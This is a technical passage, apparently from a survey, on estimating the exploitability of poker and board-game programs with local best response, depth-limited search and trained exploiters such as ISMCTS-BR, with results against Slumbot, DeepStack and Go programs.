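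Even when restricted to folding and calling, LBR won at least 407 mbb/h, eight times what a professional aims for. This restriction can make a policy look much less exploitable than it is, as Moravčík and colleagues showed by testing LBR on a player that folds to any bet and otherwise checks. In the small blind, this player must match the big blind to continue, so it folds and loses half a big blind. In the big blind, it never faces a bet from the restricted LBR, so it checks to the end and breaks even. LBR therefore wins an average of 250 mbb/h, a third of the 750 mbb/h it wins when any bet is available.

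These weaknesses barely showed in the competition. In 2016, the winning margin in every match among the top three programs was less than 24 mbb/h. Lisý and Bowling observe that Slumbot beat Act1 in direct play, although Act1 was the least exploitable program in their experiments. Moravčík and colleagues put the difference in exploitability between the two at 1,300 mbb/h.

The difference between Slumbot's and Act1's losses depends on which bet sizes LBR uses and in which rounds. LBR won 1,423 mbb/h more from Slumbot than from Act1 when it used pot-sized and all-in bets, but only 461 mbb/h more when it used 56 sizes in the last two rounds. When it used the 56 sizes in all four rounds, it won three times as much from Act1 as from Slumbot. The results show that both programs were very exploitable, but they are weak evidence about which was more exploitable.

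### Merged cards and unfamiliar bets

An abstraction can make a program exploitable either by merging hands that should be played differently or by leaving out bet sizes that an opponent might use. LBR can help separate these causes because the researcher chooses which bets it can make.

Almost every program's abstraction includes pot-sized and all-in bets. When LBR uses only those, the target doesn't have to translate unfamiliar bets into familiar ones, so Lisý and Bowling attribute its losses to merged cards. By this reasoning, Slumbot loses about 4,000 mbb/h from merged cards alone.

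Lisý and Bowling knew the exact bet sizes in the abstractions of the two Hyperborean programs, so they could run LBR with those alone. Switching to the 56 sizes, most of them outside the program's abstraction, raised LBR's winnings by 319 mbb/h against the 2013 version but not against the 2014 version. They conclude that merging cards caused considerably more of the exploitability than omitting bet sizes. This conclusion applies only to the exploitability that LBR found. A search that handled early bets better might have won more with unusual sizes.

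A program that doesn't merge cards has to save memory elsewhere. Lisý and Bowling tested a fifth program, which distinguished every hand but modeled only pot-sized and all-in bets, in a version of the game with stacks of 100 big blinds. LBR lost to it when limited to the same bets, but won 2,403 ± 87 mbb/h with the 56 sizes. It still won 1,849 mbb/h with only the minimum bet, all-in, and bets of two, four and eight times the pot.

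The weakness arose because the program treated any unfamiliar bet size as one it knew. Choosing at random between familiar sizes helped only a little, and LBR still won 1,981 ± 224 mbb/h. A program that keeps every card distinction can include very few bet sizes, so Lisý and Bowling thought that approximating an equilibrium in the full game would take "a substantial paradigm shift".

### Why LBR won more when it waited

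The rounds in which LBR bet mattered more than the bet sizes it could use. With 56 sizes available from the start, LBR won 763 mbb/h from Slumbot. When it checked or called through the first two rounds and used the same sizes afterwards, it won 3,763 mbb/h. Against both versions of Hyperborean, LBR did worse with 56 sizes in every round than with no bets, so it must have been making poor use of its early bets.

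LBR can underestimate how exploitable a policy is. Against a player who calls every bet, a best response earns about 50 big blinds per hand by waiting until all the cards are out before betting. LBR earned about 34 against the same player, with pot-sized and all-in bets available in every round.

Against a target that never folds, $f$ is zero and $w'$ equals $w$, so each extra chip in a bet changes the estimated value by

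$$w - (1 - w) = 2w - 1.$$

This is positive whenever $w$ is above one half, so LBR makes the largest possible bet as soon as its chance of winning passes 50%, even if most of the shared cards are still to come.

Suppose LBR has a 52% chance of winning before the later cards appear. Going all-in for 200 big blinds then earns $0.52 \times 200 - 0.48 \times 200 = 8$ big blinds on average. Suppose also that the later cards will raise that chance to 70% half the time and lower it to 34% the other half. A player who waits can go all-in only when the chance rises to 70%, which earns $\tfrac12 \times (0.7 - 0.3) \times 200 = 40$ big blinds on average, less a small loss from the pots the player gives up. LBR's formula leaves out this benefit because it compares betting now with never betting again.

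When Lisý and Bowling made LBR call through the first two rounds, its winnings against the always-call target rose to 49 big blinds per hand. According to their analysis, calling until the last round earns the full 50.

Competition programs do fold, which is another reason to delay LBR's bets. A large early bet may make the target fold while the pot is still small, and then it can make no more mistakes in that hand. Moravčík and colleagues add that calling in the early rounds lets the pot grow, so the target's later mistakes lose it more chips. They also tried allowing the 56 bet sizes in the second round only, with LBR limited to folding and calling afterwards. LBR then won 1,227 mbb/h from Slumbot, 983 from Hyperborean 2014 and 847 from Act1, in each case less than a third of what it won when it kept those bets for the last two rounds.

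Waiting doesn't always help, though. Lisý and Bowling also tested LBR against a player that picks its legal actions at random. When LBR could only fold or call, it won 15.7 big blinds per hand by deciding in every round, but only 2.2 when it had to call through the first two. This is probably because a random player makes many huge raises, and calling them all with poor cards is expensive. When LBR could also make pot-sized and all-in bets, waiting raised its winnings from 39.1 to 80.7 big blinds per hand. The random player loses so much because an all-in bet leaves it only two legal actions, so it folds half the time, even with hands that would clearly have won.

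Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, found that LBR won 1,388 ± 150 mbb/h from a later version of Slumbot, and that calling through the first two rounds no longer helped against it either. A setting that works well on one program may therefore not give a tight estimate for another, even a newer version of the same program.

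Milec and colleagues' method replaces the assumption that betting stops with an estimate of what each position is worth if both players play well from there on. Against the same version of Slumbot, it won 1,774 ± 137 mbb/h, more than either LBR or an earlier trained exploiter, so LBR had evidently missed a good part of the exploitability. But in small games, they sometimes found that a deeper search won less, because it exploited an early mistake and so steered away from a part of the game where the target would have made a much larger one.

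### Running cost and later use

LBR is easy to run in parallel because each hand is independent. Lisý and Bowling ran 10 to 20 copies at a time on each 24-core machine, in batches of 1,000 hands. A batch took up to half an hour with only folding and calling, and generally up to eight hours with 56 bet sizes. Reading the programs' very large policies from a shared disk took much of that time.

At the slowest of these rates, a single copy would take about 33 days to play 100,000 hands. The exact calculation for limit hold'em took 76 processor-days, for a game smaller by a factor of more than $10^{140}$. But LBR gives no indication of how far its answer is from the true exploitability.

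The method is still in use. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, applied it to successive versions of a no-limit program during training. They limited LBR to pot-sized and all-in bets and had it check or call in the first two rounds. Each measurement took about 12 processor-hours, a tenth of the processor time for each comparison with Slumbot.

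Local best response can also be applied to other games if there is some way to estimate the value of a position. Yu (2026), in *PokaiTrainer*, used it to compare two programs for competitive Pokémon, a game with hidden information and simultaneous moves. One program chose its moves by approximating an equilibrium, and the other used a tree search that does not try to find one. The two were nearly even over 2,048 games against each other, with the tree-search program winning 51.7%. The local best response won 49.6% of its games against the equilibrium program and 83.6% against the tree-search program. Yu gave the responder the target's policy and "the true world", which may include facts that the rules hide from a player, so these win rates are more reliable as a comparison between the programs than as lower bounds on exploitability.

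## When local best response fails to win: DeepStack and later poker programs (from 2017)

We know how far LBR fell short of a true best response in one of Lisý and Bowling's tests, against their fifth program ("Full Cards" in their results table). This program distinguished every hand but modeled only pot-sized and all-in bets. If the exploiter is limited to the same two bet sizes, the game is small enough to compute the best response exactly, and it wins 90 mbb/h. LBR used those bets in the last two rounds and lost 536 ± 87 mbb/h.

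The shortfall is about 626 mbb/h, seven times the exploitability LBR was supposed to measure. Some of the shortfall may come from the first two rounds, where LBR had to check or call while the best response could bet.

LBR won 2,403 mbb/h from Full Cards with 56 bet sizes, about 27 times what the best response won with two bet sizes. A crude search with the right bets can therefore win far more than an exact best response without them.

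### How LBR can lose

A best response never loses on average over the two seats, because the exploiter could always play an equilibrium policy instead. LBR can lose, because it values each action as if nobody will bet again, and a competent opponent often bets again.

Suppose one shared card is still to come but can't change who is ahead. The target has just bet 100 chips, bringing the pot to 200, and LBR's hand beats 40% of the target's range. LBR values calling at $0.4 \times 200 - 0.6 \times 100 = 20$ chips, so it calls, and the pot grows to 300.

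In the last round, the target bets 300 chips with every hand that beats LBR's and with three quarters of the hands that don't. LBR is now ahead one time in three, so calling is worth $\tfrac13 \times 600 - \tfrac23 \times 300 = 0$, the same as folding. It makes money only in the 10% of cases where the target checks. The first call was therefore worth

$$0.1 \times 300 - 100 = -70 \text{ chips}.$$

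LBR wins more from a weak program's mistakes than it loses through errors like this one. Milec and colleagues tested when this stops being true in Leduc hold'em, the six-card game, by running LBR against policies from successive stages of CFR training. LBR stopped making a profit against the policy from iteration 34, and it did worse as training continued.

A best response earns at least zero, so a loss of 400 mbb/h means that LBR did at least 400 mbb/h worse than a best response would. The loss gives no upper bound on how much a better exploiter could win.

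### DeepStack

DeepStack, which Moravčík and colleagues introduced in 2017, solves a small part of the game each time it has to act, starting from the actual cards and pot, instead of storing a complete policy. It usually looks ahead to the end of the current betting round and uses a neural network to estimate what each hand is worth after that. The older programs had lost to LBR because they merged similar hands and translated unfamiliar bets into familiar ones. DeepStack never has to translate bets, and it groups similar hands only when estimating the value of later play.

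The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb/h against Full Cards and DeepStack. Full Cards played with stacks of 100 big blinds and DeepStack with 200.

| Bets LBR considers | Rounds in which it can bet | Full Cards | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fold or call only) | None | −424 ± 37 | −428 ± 87 |
| Pot-sized and all-in | Last two | −536 ± 87 | −383 ± 219 |
| 56 sizes | Last two | 2,403 ± 87 | −775 ± 255 |
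| 56 sizes | Second only | 1,008 ± 68 | −602 ± 214 |

Only the tests with 56 bet sizes show that one of the programs loses more than three times as much as a player who folds every hand. In the first two rows, the programs look about equally hard to exploit. Moravčík and colleagues chose the last setting because DeepStack relies most heavily on its neural networks in the second round, but LBR found no weakness there either.

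They also varied the bets DeepStack considered for its own next action. LBR, using pot-sized and all-in bets, lost between 383 and 479 mbb/h to the three versions they tried. Each test lasted 10,000 hands and had a margin of error of more than 200 mbb/h, too wide to rank the versions.

Narrower margins of error would have taken much more computing time. DeepStack averaged 7.2 seconds of computing per hand against human players. LBR needs a new solution for each bet it considers, so considering 56 bet sizes could take nearly seven minutes per hand, based on Lisý and Bowling's estimate of the overhead. At that rate, the 100,000 hands they played against each older program would take over a year on one graphics card.

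Eleven human professionals each completed 3,000 hands against DeepStack, and after an adjustment for luck, six of them lost 212 mbb/h or less. LBR lost 383 mbb/h in its best setting, even though it had access to the probability of every action DeepStack could take and the professionals didn't. The margins of error are wide, but a search close to a best response should have done much better.

### Two readings of a loss

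Moravčík and colleagues concluded that either DeepStack is substantially less exploitable than the older programs, or finding its weaknesses takes a more sophisticated lookahead.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *OpenHoldem*, trained a neural network to play no-limit hold'em by having it play against earlier versions of itself. Training took three days on a single server with eight graphics cards. LBR lost to the program by 336 mbb/h over 40,000 hands. The researchers acknowledged that this didn't prove the program flawless, but they took it as evidence of low exploitability, which they attributed mainly to how the network represents the game and how they trained it.

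Full Cards beat LBR by more than that, 536 mbb/h, when LBR could make only pot-sized and all-in bets. Full Cards has low exploitability if opponents stick to those two sizes, but in the full game it is exploitable for well over 2,000 mbb/h, so the same reasoning would give the wrong answer for it.

So it matters a lot which bets LBR could use against the OpenHoldem program. Li and colleagues report a single result, without the list of bets or a confidence interval. Their network's input also records each bet as one of a fixed number of options, nine in their experiments, which suggests that the program has to round unusual bet sizes, the practice that made Full Cards so exploitable. They propose training an exploiter by reinforcement learning as a second test, but report no results for it.

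Moravčík and colleagues' interpretation is better supported. They tried 56 bet sizes, so DeepStack doesn't seem to share the weakness that LBR found in Full Cards. LBR also won more than 3,000 mbb/h from each of the older programs, so DeepStack is likely much less exploitable than they were. But a best response wins 90 mbb/h from Full Cards, which shows that a better search can profit where LBR loses heavily. If LBR fell short by the same 626 mbb/h against DeepStack, DeepStack would be exploitable for about 240 mbb/h, nearly five times what a professional aims to win. We have no particular reason to expect the same shortfall, so this only roughly indicates how much exploitability an LBR loss could hide.

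### Assuming good play after the lookahead

Milec and colleagues' method, continual depth-limited best response, builds the game tree from the current position down to a fixed depth and uses the target's actual probabilities there. At the bottom of the tree, it uses a value function that assumes both sides play well from then on, whereas LBR assumes that betting stops. In the example above, an accurate value function would assign the call a value of at most −70 chips, so the exploiter would fold.

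A hand's value at the bottom of the tree depends on both players' ranges there, and the exploiter's range changes whenever its policy higher in the tree changes. The method therefore adjusts the policy and recalculates the values several times, then chooses an action and starts again from the next position.

With an exact value function, this exploiter always earns at least the value of the game, so it can't lose on average over the two seats. An equilibrium policy would guarantee that much, and the search looks for a policy at least as good. Neural networks only approximate the values, so the guarantee is weaker in practice.

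Leduc hold'em is small enough for exact calculation, so Milec and colleagues could measure how close their estimates came to the exact values. Against a player that acted at random, an exploiter looking one action ahead won 74.4% of what a best response would win. Looking three actions ahead raised this to 96%, and five to 97.1%. In three versions of Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes, an exploiter looking three actions ahead won as much as a best response would.

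Against the newer version of Slumbot in no-limit hold'em, their method won 386 mbb/h more than LBR, an improvement of 28%. Both methods used only pot-sized and all-in bets. If the two measurements are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 200 mbb/h, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. Slumbot is an abstraction-based program that LBR could already beat, so the result doesn't show whether a deeper search would find a weakness in DeepStack.

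### Using the target's own later play

An exploiter that assumes good play after the lookahead can't plan for mistakes that the target will make later. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) demonstrate this in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* with a tiny version of Battleships, in which each player hides a one-cell ship on a two-by-two grid. Their target always shoots at the top-left cell last, so an exploiter who puts the ship there can win every game. Depth-limited best response earned only 0.25, the value of the game under perfect play, when it looked one or two of the target's moves ahead, but it found the winning placement when it looked three ahead.

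The 2025 method finds the winning placement with a lookahead of one. At the bottom of the tree, it estimates what happens next by having the target play its real policy and the exploiter follow whichever of a small portfolio of prepared strategies does best. In larger games, it estimates these values by playing out sample games. Because the target's policy is now fixed to the end of the game, one backward pass through the tree is enough. In poker, the search also needs to consider only the hands the target might hold, given the exploiter's own cards, instead of every possible hand for both players.

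The gains over depth-limited best response depend on where the target policy makes mistakes. In Leduc hold'em, one test opponent only checks or folds in the first round, then bets or calls in the second, but folds if it can no longer raise. The new method won 4.2 chips per hand from this opponent, while the older method won 1. Against 1,000 randomly generated policies, the averages were 2.54 and 2.48, an improvement of only about 2.5%.

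The method also worked on a five-by-five Battleships board with two ships each, a game with more than $10^{50}$ possible histories. The target again avoided the top-left cell until last, and the exploiter correctly placed a ship there. In a harder test, the target shot at that cell earlier with a probability of 5%. The search found the right placement in 83% of trials with one sample game per position, and in all trials with five.

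The tightness of this method's lower bound depends partly on the portfolio. In Leduc hold'em, the portfolio held two strategies, one very passive and one very aggressive. In large games, a portfolio can't include every strategy that might be useful. The paper estimates that a medium-sized Battleships game would need about $10^{25}$ of them. The experiments don't include LBR or no-limit hold'em, so they don't show how much more than LBR the method would win from a program like DeepStack.

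### LBR in recent work

LBR still appears in papers on no-limit hold'em, sometimes with results that are hard to interpret. Kubíček and colleagues report a "local best response value" of −1,622.7 ± 158.9 for the final version of their 2026 program, but don't say whether the minus sign means that LBR or the program lost.

If the program lost, it is exploitable for at least about 1,460 mbb/h, roughly twice what a player loses by always folding. If LBR lost, the test found no weakness. It seems more likely that the program lost, because the paper plots the LBR results as part of the program's "head-to-head performance". A loss that large for LBR would also be more than double its worst result against DeepStack. The program was about even with Slumbot, finishing ahead by 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/h over 900,000 hands, but this doesn't settle the question because close matches between very exploitable programs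 are common.

For games other than hold'em that are too complex for exact calculation, the same paper instead trains an exploiter with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Some of these estimates were also negative, in a game where players compete for a series of bases by secretly committing resources to each. The paper explains that the trained exploiter had failed to find a best response, so its result was only a lower bound.

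*NashPG* (2025) also uses PPO where exact calculation is infeasible, training an exploiter from scratch against each saved version of the policy. Unlike LBR, a trained exploiter can learn from the results of play, so it doesn't need a rule for valuing a poker bet or access to the target's probabilities.

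## Training an exploiter with reinforcement learning and search (2017 to 2022)

Amy Greenwald, Jiacui Li and Eric Sodomka argued for finding best responses by reinforcement learning in a chapter of *Rohit Parikh on logic, language and society* (2017). When the target is fixed, the optimal policy that such an algorithm looks for is a best response. In *Approximating Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Incomplete Information and Multi-Unit Demand*, Greenwald, Sodomka and Li (2012) had looked for approximate equilibria in auctions where bidders don't know how much their rivals value the goods and see only some of their rivals' actions. Their method predicted how the other bidders would behave and then optimised against the prediction.

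Finding a best response in a small game doesn't require learning. *Best-response play in partially observable card games* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2005) gives exact best responses for a poker game with eight cards. Each player starts with two coins, puts one in, receives one card and may bet the other coin. A player who knows the opponent's policy can use their own card and the betting so far to calculate the probability of each card the opponent might hold. There are only a few combinations of card and betting, so a standard planning algorithm can find the best action for each one.

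Oliehoek and colleagues used equilibrium policies as their targets. Under equilibrium play, the dealer, who acts second, earns 0.0625 coins per hand. The best responses earned exactly 0.0625 as the dealer and −0.0625 in the other seat. These average to zero, which is the correct exploitability for an equilibrium policy.

No-limit hold'em has about $10^{160}$ information sets, so an exploiter has to learn from a sample of hands and generalize to situations it hasn't seen, which neural networks can do. *Approximate Exploitability* combines a neural network with tree search in an algorithm called information set Monte Carlo tree search best response (ISMCTS-BR).

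### How ISMCTS-BR chooses a move and learns

LBR searches one action ahead and uses a poker-specific rule to estimate the value of later play. ISMCTS-BR searches further ahead and learns its value estimates, so it can also be used in games without a known rule of this kind. Its search and training methods come from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, but it trains only an exploiter against a fixed target instead of learning through self-play.

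When the exploiter has to act, the algorithm calculates the exact probability of every hidden state that fits what the exploiter has observed. In poker, this distribution is the target's range, and the calculation is the same Bayesian update that LBR uses. The algorithm then simulates the rest of the game many times (800 per decision in the 2020 version's hidden-information games), starting each simulation from a hidden state drawn from that distribution.

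Whenever it is the target's turn in a simulation, the algorithm looks up the target's policy for that state and follows it. At the exploiter's turns, it has to balance actions that have done well so far against actions it has hardly tried. Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models*, write out the usual scoring rule for a later version of the algorithm. In each information set $s$, the search takes the action $a$ with the highest value of

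$$\frac{W(s,a)}{N(s,a)} + c\,p(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{N(s,a)+1}.$$

$N(s)$ is the number of simulations that have passed through $s$, $N(s,a)$ is the number that took action $a$ there, and $W(s,a)$ is their total payoff. The network supplies $p(s,a)$, its initial preference for the action, and $c$ is a constant.

Suppose that 30 simulations have tried calling, for an average payoff of 0.2, and five have tried raising, for an average of 0.1. If the network gives calling 0.6 and raising 0.4, and $c$ is 1, then calling scores about 0.31 and raising about 0.49. The next simulation therefore tries raising, although calling has the better average. As the simulations accumulate, the second term shrinks and the average payoffs count for more.

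A simulation stops when the game ends or it reaches a situation that isn't in the tree yet. If the game has ended, the algorithm uses the real payoff. Otherwise, it adds the new situation to the tree and uses the network's estimate of the exploiter's eventual payoff. It then adds the result to the totals for every action the exploiter took along the way. The algorithm keeps these totals for each information set, so simulations with different hidden cards update the same totals, and the exploiter cannot play differently against aces than against a pair of twos.

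After the last simulation, the exploiter chooses its real action according to how often the search tried each one. Those frequencies also become training data. Let $\mathbf{n}$ be the share of simulations that went to each action, $z$ the exploiter's final payoff in the game, and $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$ the network's action preferences and payoff estimate. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

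$$(z-v)^2 - \mathbf{n}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + k\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term moves the payoff estimate towards the actual result, the second moves the preferences towards the search's choices, and the third, with a small constant $k$, keeps the weights from growing too large. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better examples.

### Why the distribution of hidden cards matters

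Ordinary information set search does not sample hidden states from the exact distribution. Timbers and colleagues note that it can beat basic players but does not converge to a best response, however long it runs.

Kuhn poker is enough to show the problem. Suppose the exploiter holds the queen and the target, which bets every king but only one jack in ten, has just bet. A search that ignores this betting pattern treats the king and the jack as equally likely. Calling then seems to win two chips as often as it loses two, for an average of zero, while folding loses one chip. But the probability that the target holds the jack is really $0.1/(1+0.1)$, or $1/11$, so

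$$\text{call: } \tfrac{1}{11}(2) - \tfrac{10}{11}(2) \approx -1.64, \qquad \text{fold: } -1.$$

A best response folds. Running more simulations won't correct the other search, because every one of them draws from the wrong distribution.

The method needs exact probabilities, which restricts it to certain games. Li, Lanctot and colleagues explain that the algorithm must list every possible hidden state and calculate how likely the target's play was to lead to each one. The list has at most 1,225 entries in two-player hold'em, but it can be far too long to write down in a game with many hidden pieces or long sequences of hidden moves.

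Their own method, GenBR, replaces both steps with a second network that generates hidden states. The program has access to the true hidden state of each practice game and trains this network to predict it from what the exploiter could see. The practice games are against the opponents the exploiter is learning to beat, so hidden states occur in them about as often as the exact calculation would predict. During the search, the network receives only the exploiter's own information, so the exploiter still follows the rules. Errors in the generated states make the exploiter weaker, which loosens the lower bound but doesn't invalidate it.

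### Targets that return only a move

ISMCTS-BR needs the target's action probabilities for every hand in the range, and again at every simulated turn. Some programs take too long to compute them, and others return only a move.

For a slow program, Timbers and colleagues suggest training a fast imitation and having the exploiter search against that. An imitation also works for a black box, meaning a program that returns only its chosen move. Another option is to query the black box repeatedly in the same situation and count how often it chooses each move, but measuring a 30% probability to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 320 queries. At that rate, updating the probabilities of 1,225 hands after a single bet would take nearly 400,000 queries.

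The lower bound is valid with either substitute, as long as the researchers score the finished exploiter in games against the real target. The exploiter uses the imitation only to plan. Scoring it against the imitation would measure the imitation's weaknesses, some of which the target may not have.

An exploiter can also learn from ordinary play, without any model of the target's probabilities. Shah, Anandanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms*, give algorithms for this with a guarantee on the result. Let $\rho(\sigma)$ be the exploiter's payoff at a particular ending $\sigma$ of the game, and let $q(\sigma)$ be the probability that the deal and the target's moves lead there if the exploiter makes the necessary moves. The value of a deterministic exploiter policy is then

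$$V = \sum_{\sigma \in X} q(\sigma)\,\rho(\sigma),$$

where $X$ is the set of endings that the policy allows.

The rules of the game give the payoffs, so the exploiter has to learn only the probabilities $q$. One game provides information about many policies at once, because they share the same endings. Testing policies one at a time would be infeasible, since their number grows exponentially with the number of situations in which the exploiter may have to act.

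With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Shah and colleagues prove that the estimate of a given policy's value is too low by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{8}{3n}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

with probability at most $\delta$, where $n$ is the number of games that provide information about the policy's least-tested ending. A similar bound covers estimates that are too high. For a margin of 0.01 and a 5% chance of error, $n$ is about 80,000, and comparing many policies at once takes more. One of their algorithms stops when it can guarantee, with a chosen probability, that its policy is within a chosen distance of a best response.

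Shah and colleagues tested their algorithms on Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em and a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves and millions of states. The algorithms consistently did better than the alternatives, but they keep counts for every ending of the game, which is impossible in no-limit hold'em.

### Checks against known answers

ISMCTS-BR has no such guarantee, so Timbers and colleagues first tried it on targets whose exploitability they knew or could bound. In 11 of 13 games, the exploiter won at least 95% of what a best response would win against one such target, which chose its legal moves at random. The 11 games included Leduc hold'em, three sizes of Goofspiel, Connect Four, and five versions of Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a mostly hidden fugitive.

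The two exceptions were limit hold'em and chess, both at 90%. Nobody can calculate an exact best response in chess, Go or the full version of Scotland Yard, so the researchers assumed that a best response would beat a random player every time. The 2020 version of the paper reports that about 10% of the exploiter's chess games ended in draws, which would account for the shortfall in chess.

The next table shows the exploiter's winnings against poker players that follow very simple rules, as a share of what a best response would win. In no-limit hold'em, the only bets allowed were pot-sized and all-in.

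| Target | Leduc hold'em | Limit hold'em | No-limit hold'em |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always calls | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| Calls or raises with equal probability | 100% | 94% | at least 95% |
| Always raises | 99% | 89% | at least 77% |

The last two no-limit figures are minimums because the exact best-response values are unknown. The researchers divided the exploiter's winnings by 50 big blinds per hand, roughly the most anyone can win from a player who never folds. The 77% represents winnings of about 38.5 big blinds per hand, and the true share is higher if a best response would win less than 50.

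These players are unusually easy to learn about because they act the same way whatever cards they hold. Even so, the exploiter did worse against them in limit hold'em than in Leduc, so a good result in a small game doesn't guarantee a good one in a large game.

For a harder test, Timbers and colleagues used policies that respond to the state of the game. They ran CFR+, a faster variant of CFR, for only 10 iterations on seven small games, which produced rough equilibrium policies that were still somewhat exploitable. ISMCTS-BR found between 94.9% and 99.9% of their exploitability. With more iterations, the estimates stayed close to the exact values, but small absolute errors became large percentages as the exploitability approached zero. A percentage from one of these tests therefore can't be applied to a well-trained policy.

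The 2020 version also includes a target trained by reinforcement learning, a Leduc player that learned over 100,000 games with A2C, a standard algorithm. This player's NashConv was 4.78 chips, slightly worse than random play at 4.74. A near-perfect CFR+ policy won only 30% of the most that could be won from this player, while the trained exploiter won 93%.

### Comparison with LBR

In limit hold'em, Timbers and colleagues could compare both methods with exact values. The table gives NashConv in mbb/h, which is twice the exploitability.

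| Target | ISMCTS-BR | LBR | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,270 | 2,310 | 2,330 |
| Random | 7,960 | 5,690 | 8,800 |

Against the random player, ISMCTS-BR found 90% of the exact value and LBR found 65%. LBR assumes that betting will stop, which is a poor assumption against a player who may raise or fold at any moment.

LBR did slightly better against the player who always calls, where its assumption is nearly true. Limit bets have a fixed size, so an early bet doesn't use up chips the exploiter would rather bet later. The best policy is therefore to bet in every round where the chance of winning is above one half, which is what LBR does. The remaining difference of 20 mbb/h is within its sampling error.

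The trained exploiter also did better than LBR in some no-limit tests. Against a player who calls or raises with equal probability, it won 47.9 big blinds per hand, compared with 24.4 for the best LBR result. Against a player who always calls, it won 49.7, only slightly more than LBR's 49.0.

These figures come from the 2022 paper. The preprint server may still supply the 2020 version, which calls the algorithm ABR, for approximate best response, and gives different results. It estimated NashConv at 1,610 mbb/h for the player who always calls, 660 below the 2022 figure, and at 8,710 mbb/h for the random player, 750 above the 2022 figure. Both sets of results are lower bounds, so the higher figure for each player is the better estimate. The differences also show how much the result can depend on the details of training, even when much the same team uses much the same method.

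### The result against Slumbot

Timbers and colleagues also trained an exploiter against Slumbot. Using pot-sized and all-in bets, the exploiter won 1,259 mbb/h. That was more than the 763 mbb/h that LBR had won with 56 bet sizes in every round, but much less than the 4,020 mbb/h that LBR had won by checking or calling through the first two rounds and then using the same bet sizes as the exploiter.

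The trained exploiter could have played the same way, since it was allowed to check or call in the first two rounds and had the same bets available later. If the two copies of Slumbot were identical, the exploiter could have played a policy that wins 4,020 mbb/h, so its limited list of bets can't explain why training produced one that won less than a third as much.

Timbers and colleagues attribute LBR's high score to hand-tuning by people who knew poker. ISMCTS-BR had no such tuning, and they consider its result good evidence that a general method can find substantial weaknesses in a strong program. That is a reasonable defence of the algorithm, but the higher lower bound is more informative about how exploitable Slumbot is, whether the winning policy came from poker knowledge or from training.

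The copies were not quite identical. Slumbot's author, Eric Jackson, supplied the 2016 data files, but the researchers ran them with newer code and a configuration that he believed was the closest match. The difference may matter, because LBR won only 1,388 mbb/h from the newer version of Slumbot that Milec and colleagues tested. If the reproduction behaved like that version, the trained exploiter did about as well as LBR. Either way, the trained exploiter required far more computation and did not produce a tighter bound.

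### The cost of training

Each of the 2022 experiments used about 128 TPUv4 chips (Google's specialised processors for neural networks) to play games and four TPUv2 chips to train the network. The 2020 experiments in large games used 64 TPUs to play and four to train, and ran for a day. If the 2022 experiments also ran for a day, each used about 132 chip-days.

For comparison, the exact calculation for limit hold'em took 76 days on one ordinary processor. The gap is much wider in Leduc hold'em, a small game, where the 2020 version reports 30 microseconds for an exact best response and 150 seconds for the trained one, about five million times as long. The paper states that there is no strong reason to use the approximation where exact calculation is feasible, and it recommends LBR as a strong technique for poker. The trained best response has the advantage of also working in games where neither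 exact calculation nor LBR is available.

Despite all this hardware, the exploiter's network trained for only 100,000 steps, an eighth as many as AlphaZero's, with 2,048 positions in each step. Longer training might have raised some of the estimates. Timbers and colleagues generally reported the average result over the last five network updates instead of the best one, which avoids selection bias.

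### Difficulty of learning as a second measure

Training an exploiter also shows how its winnings grow over time, which an exact calculation doesn't. In Leduc hold'em, Timbers and colleagues compared two policies with nearly equal exact exploitability, one that always folds (1) and one produced by seven iterations of CFR+ (1.01). The exploiter took longer to learn to beat the CFR+ policy.

This fits what the exploiter has to learn in each case. Any bet wins the pot against the player who always folds, and the exploiter learns this almost immediately from practice games. The CFR+ policy plays many hands sensibly, so its mistakes are harder to find, and exploiting them requires different actions with different cards.

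Davis (2015) made a similar criticism earlier, in a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, arguing that exploitability doesn't reflect how likely the worst case is and often correlates poorly with results against a variety of opponents. Davis proposed measuring policies against a class of adaptive opponents called "pretty-good responses" instead. The exploiter's learning curve similarly gives some idea of how much effort an opponent would need to exploit the program, which matters if opponents have only limited access to it. Developers can also look through the exploiter's winning games to see where the program goes wrong.

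However, a learning curve depends on the learner as well as the target. A different network or search might find the same weakness much sooner, and a person who understands the game might see it at once. The curve also can't show how much exploitability remains. If the winnings level off, the exploiter may have found a best response or may be stuck on a mediocre policy. In Leduc, we can tell which only because we know the exact value.

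The 2020 version describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AlphaZero-style chess program and then tried to exploit copies saved at different stages of training. The exploiter learned to beat the copy saved at 50,000 training steps, but not those saved at 100,000 steps or later. Repeated runs gave similar results.

The full program could beat the chess engine Stockfish only up to level 5 of its difficulty settings, so the later versions had not necessarily become very hard to exploit. Stockfish on a higher setting would probably have given a better lower bound on exploitability than the trained exploiter, without any training against the target.

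According to the researchers, the exploiter had nothing to learn from because it never won. In poker, a bad exploiter can improve gradually by losing fewer chips, but in chess every loss counts the same. They suggested starting with a network trained to predict the results of the target's self-play games. For Go, they later trained the exploiter against a weakened target instead, then strengthened the target in stages.

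## Exploiters of strong Go programs: how the estimate rose with the search (from 2022)

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. An untrained exploiter loses practically every game to a strong Go program, so it faces the same problem as the chess exploiter that never won and had nothing to learn from.

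The usual scoring rules include a half point that prevents draws. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and an exploiter plays half its games as Black and half as White. If it wins a share $w$ of them, the target's exploitability is at least $2w - 1$. This bound is negative, and so useless, for any win rate below 50%.

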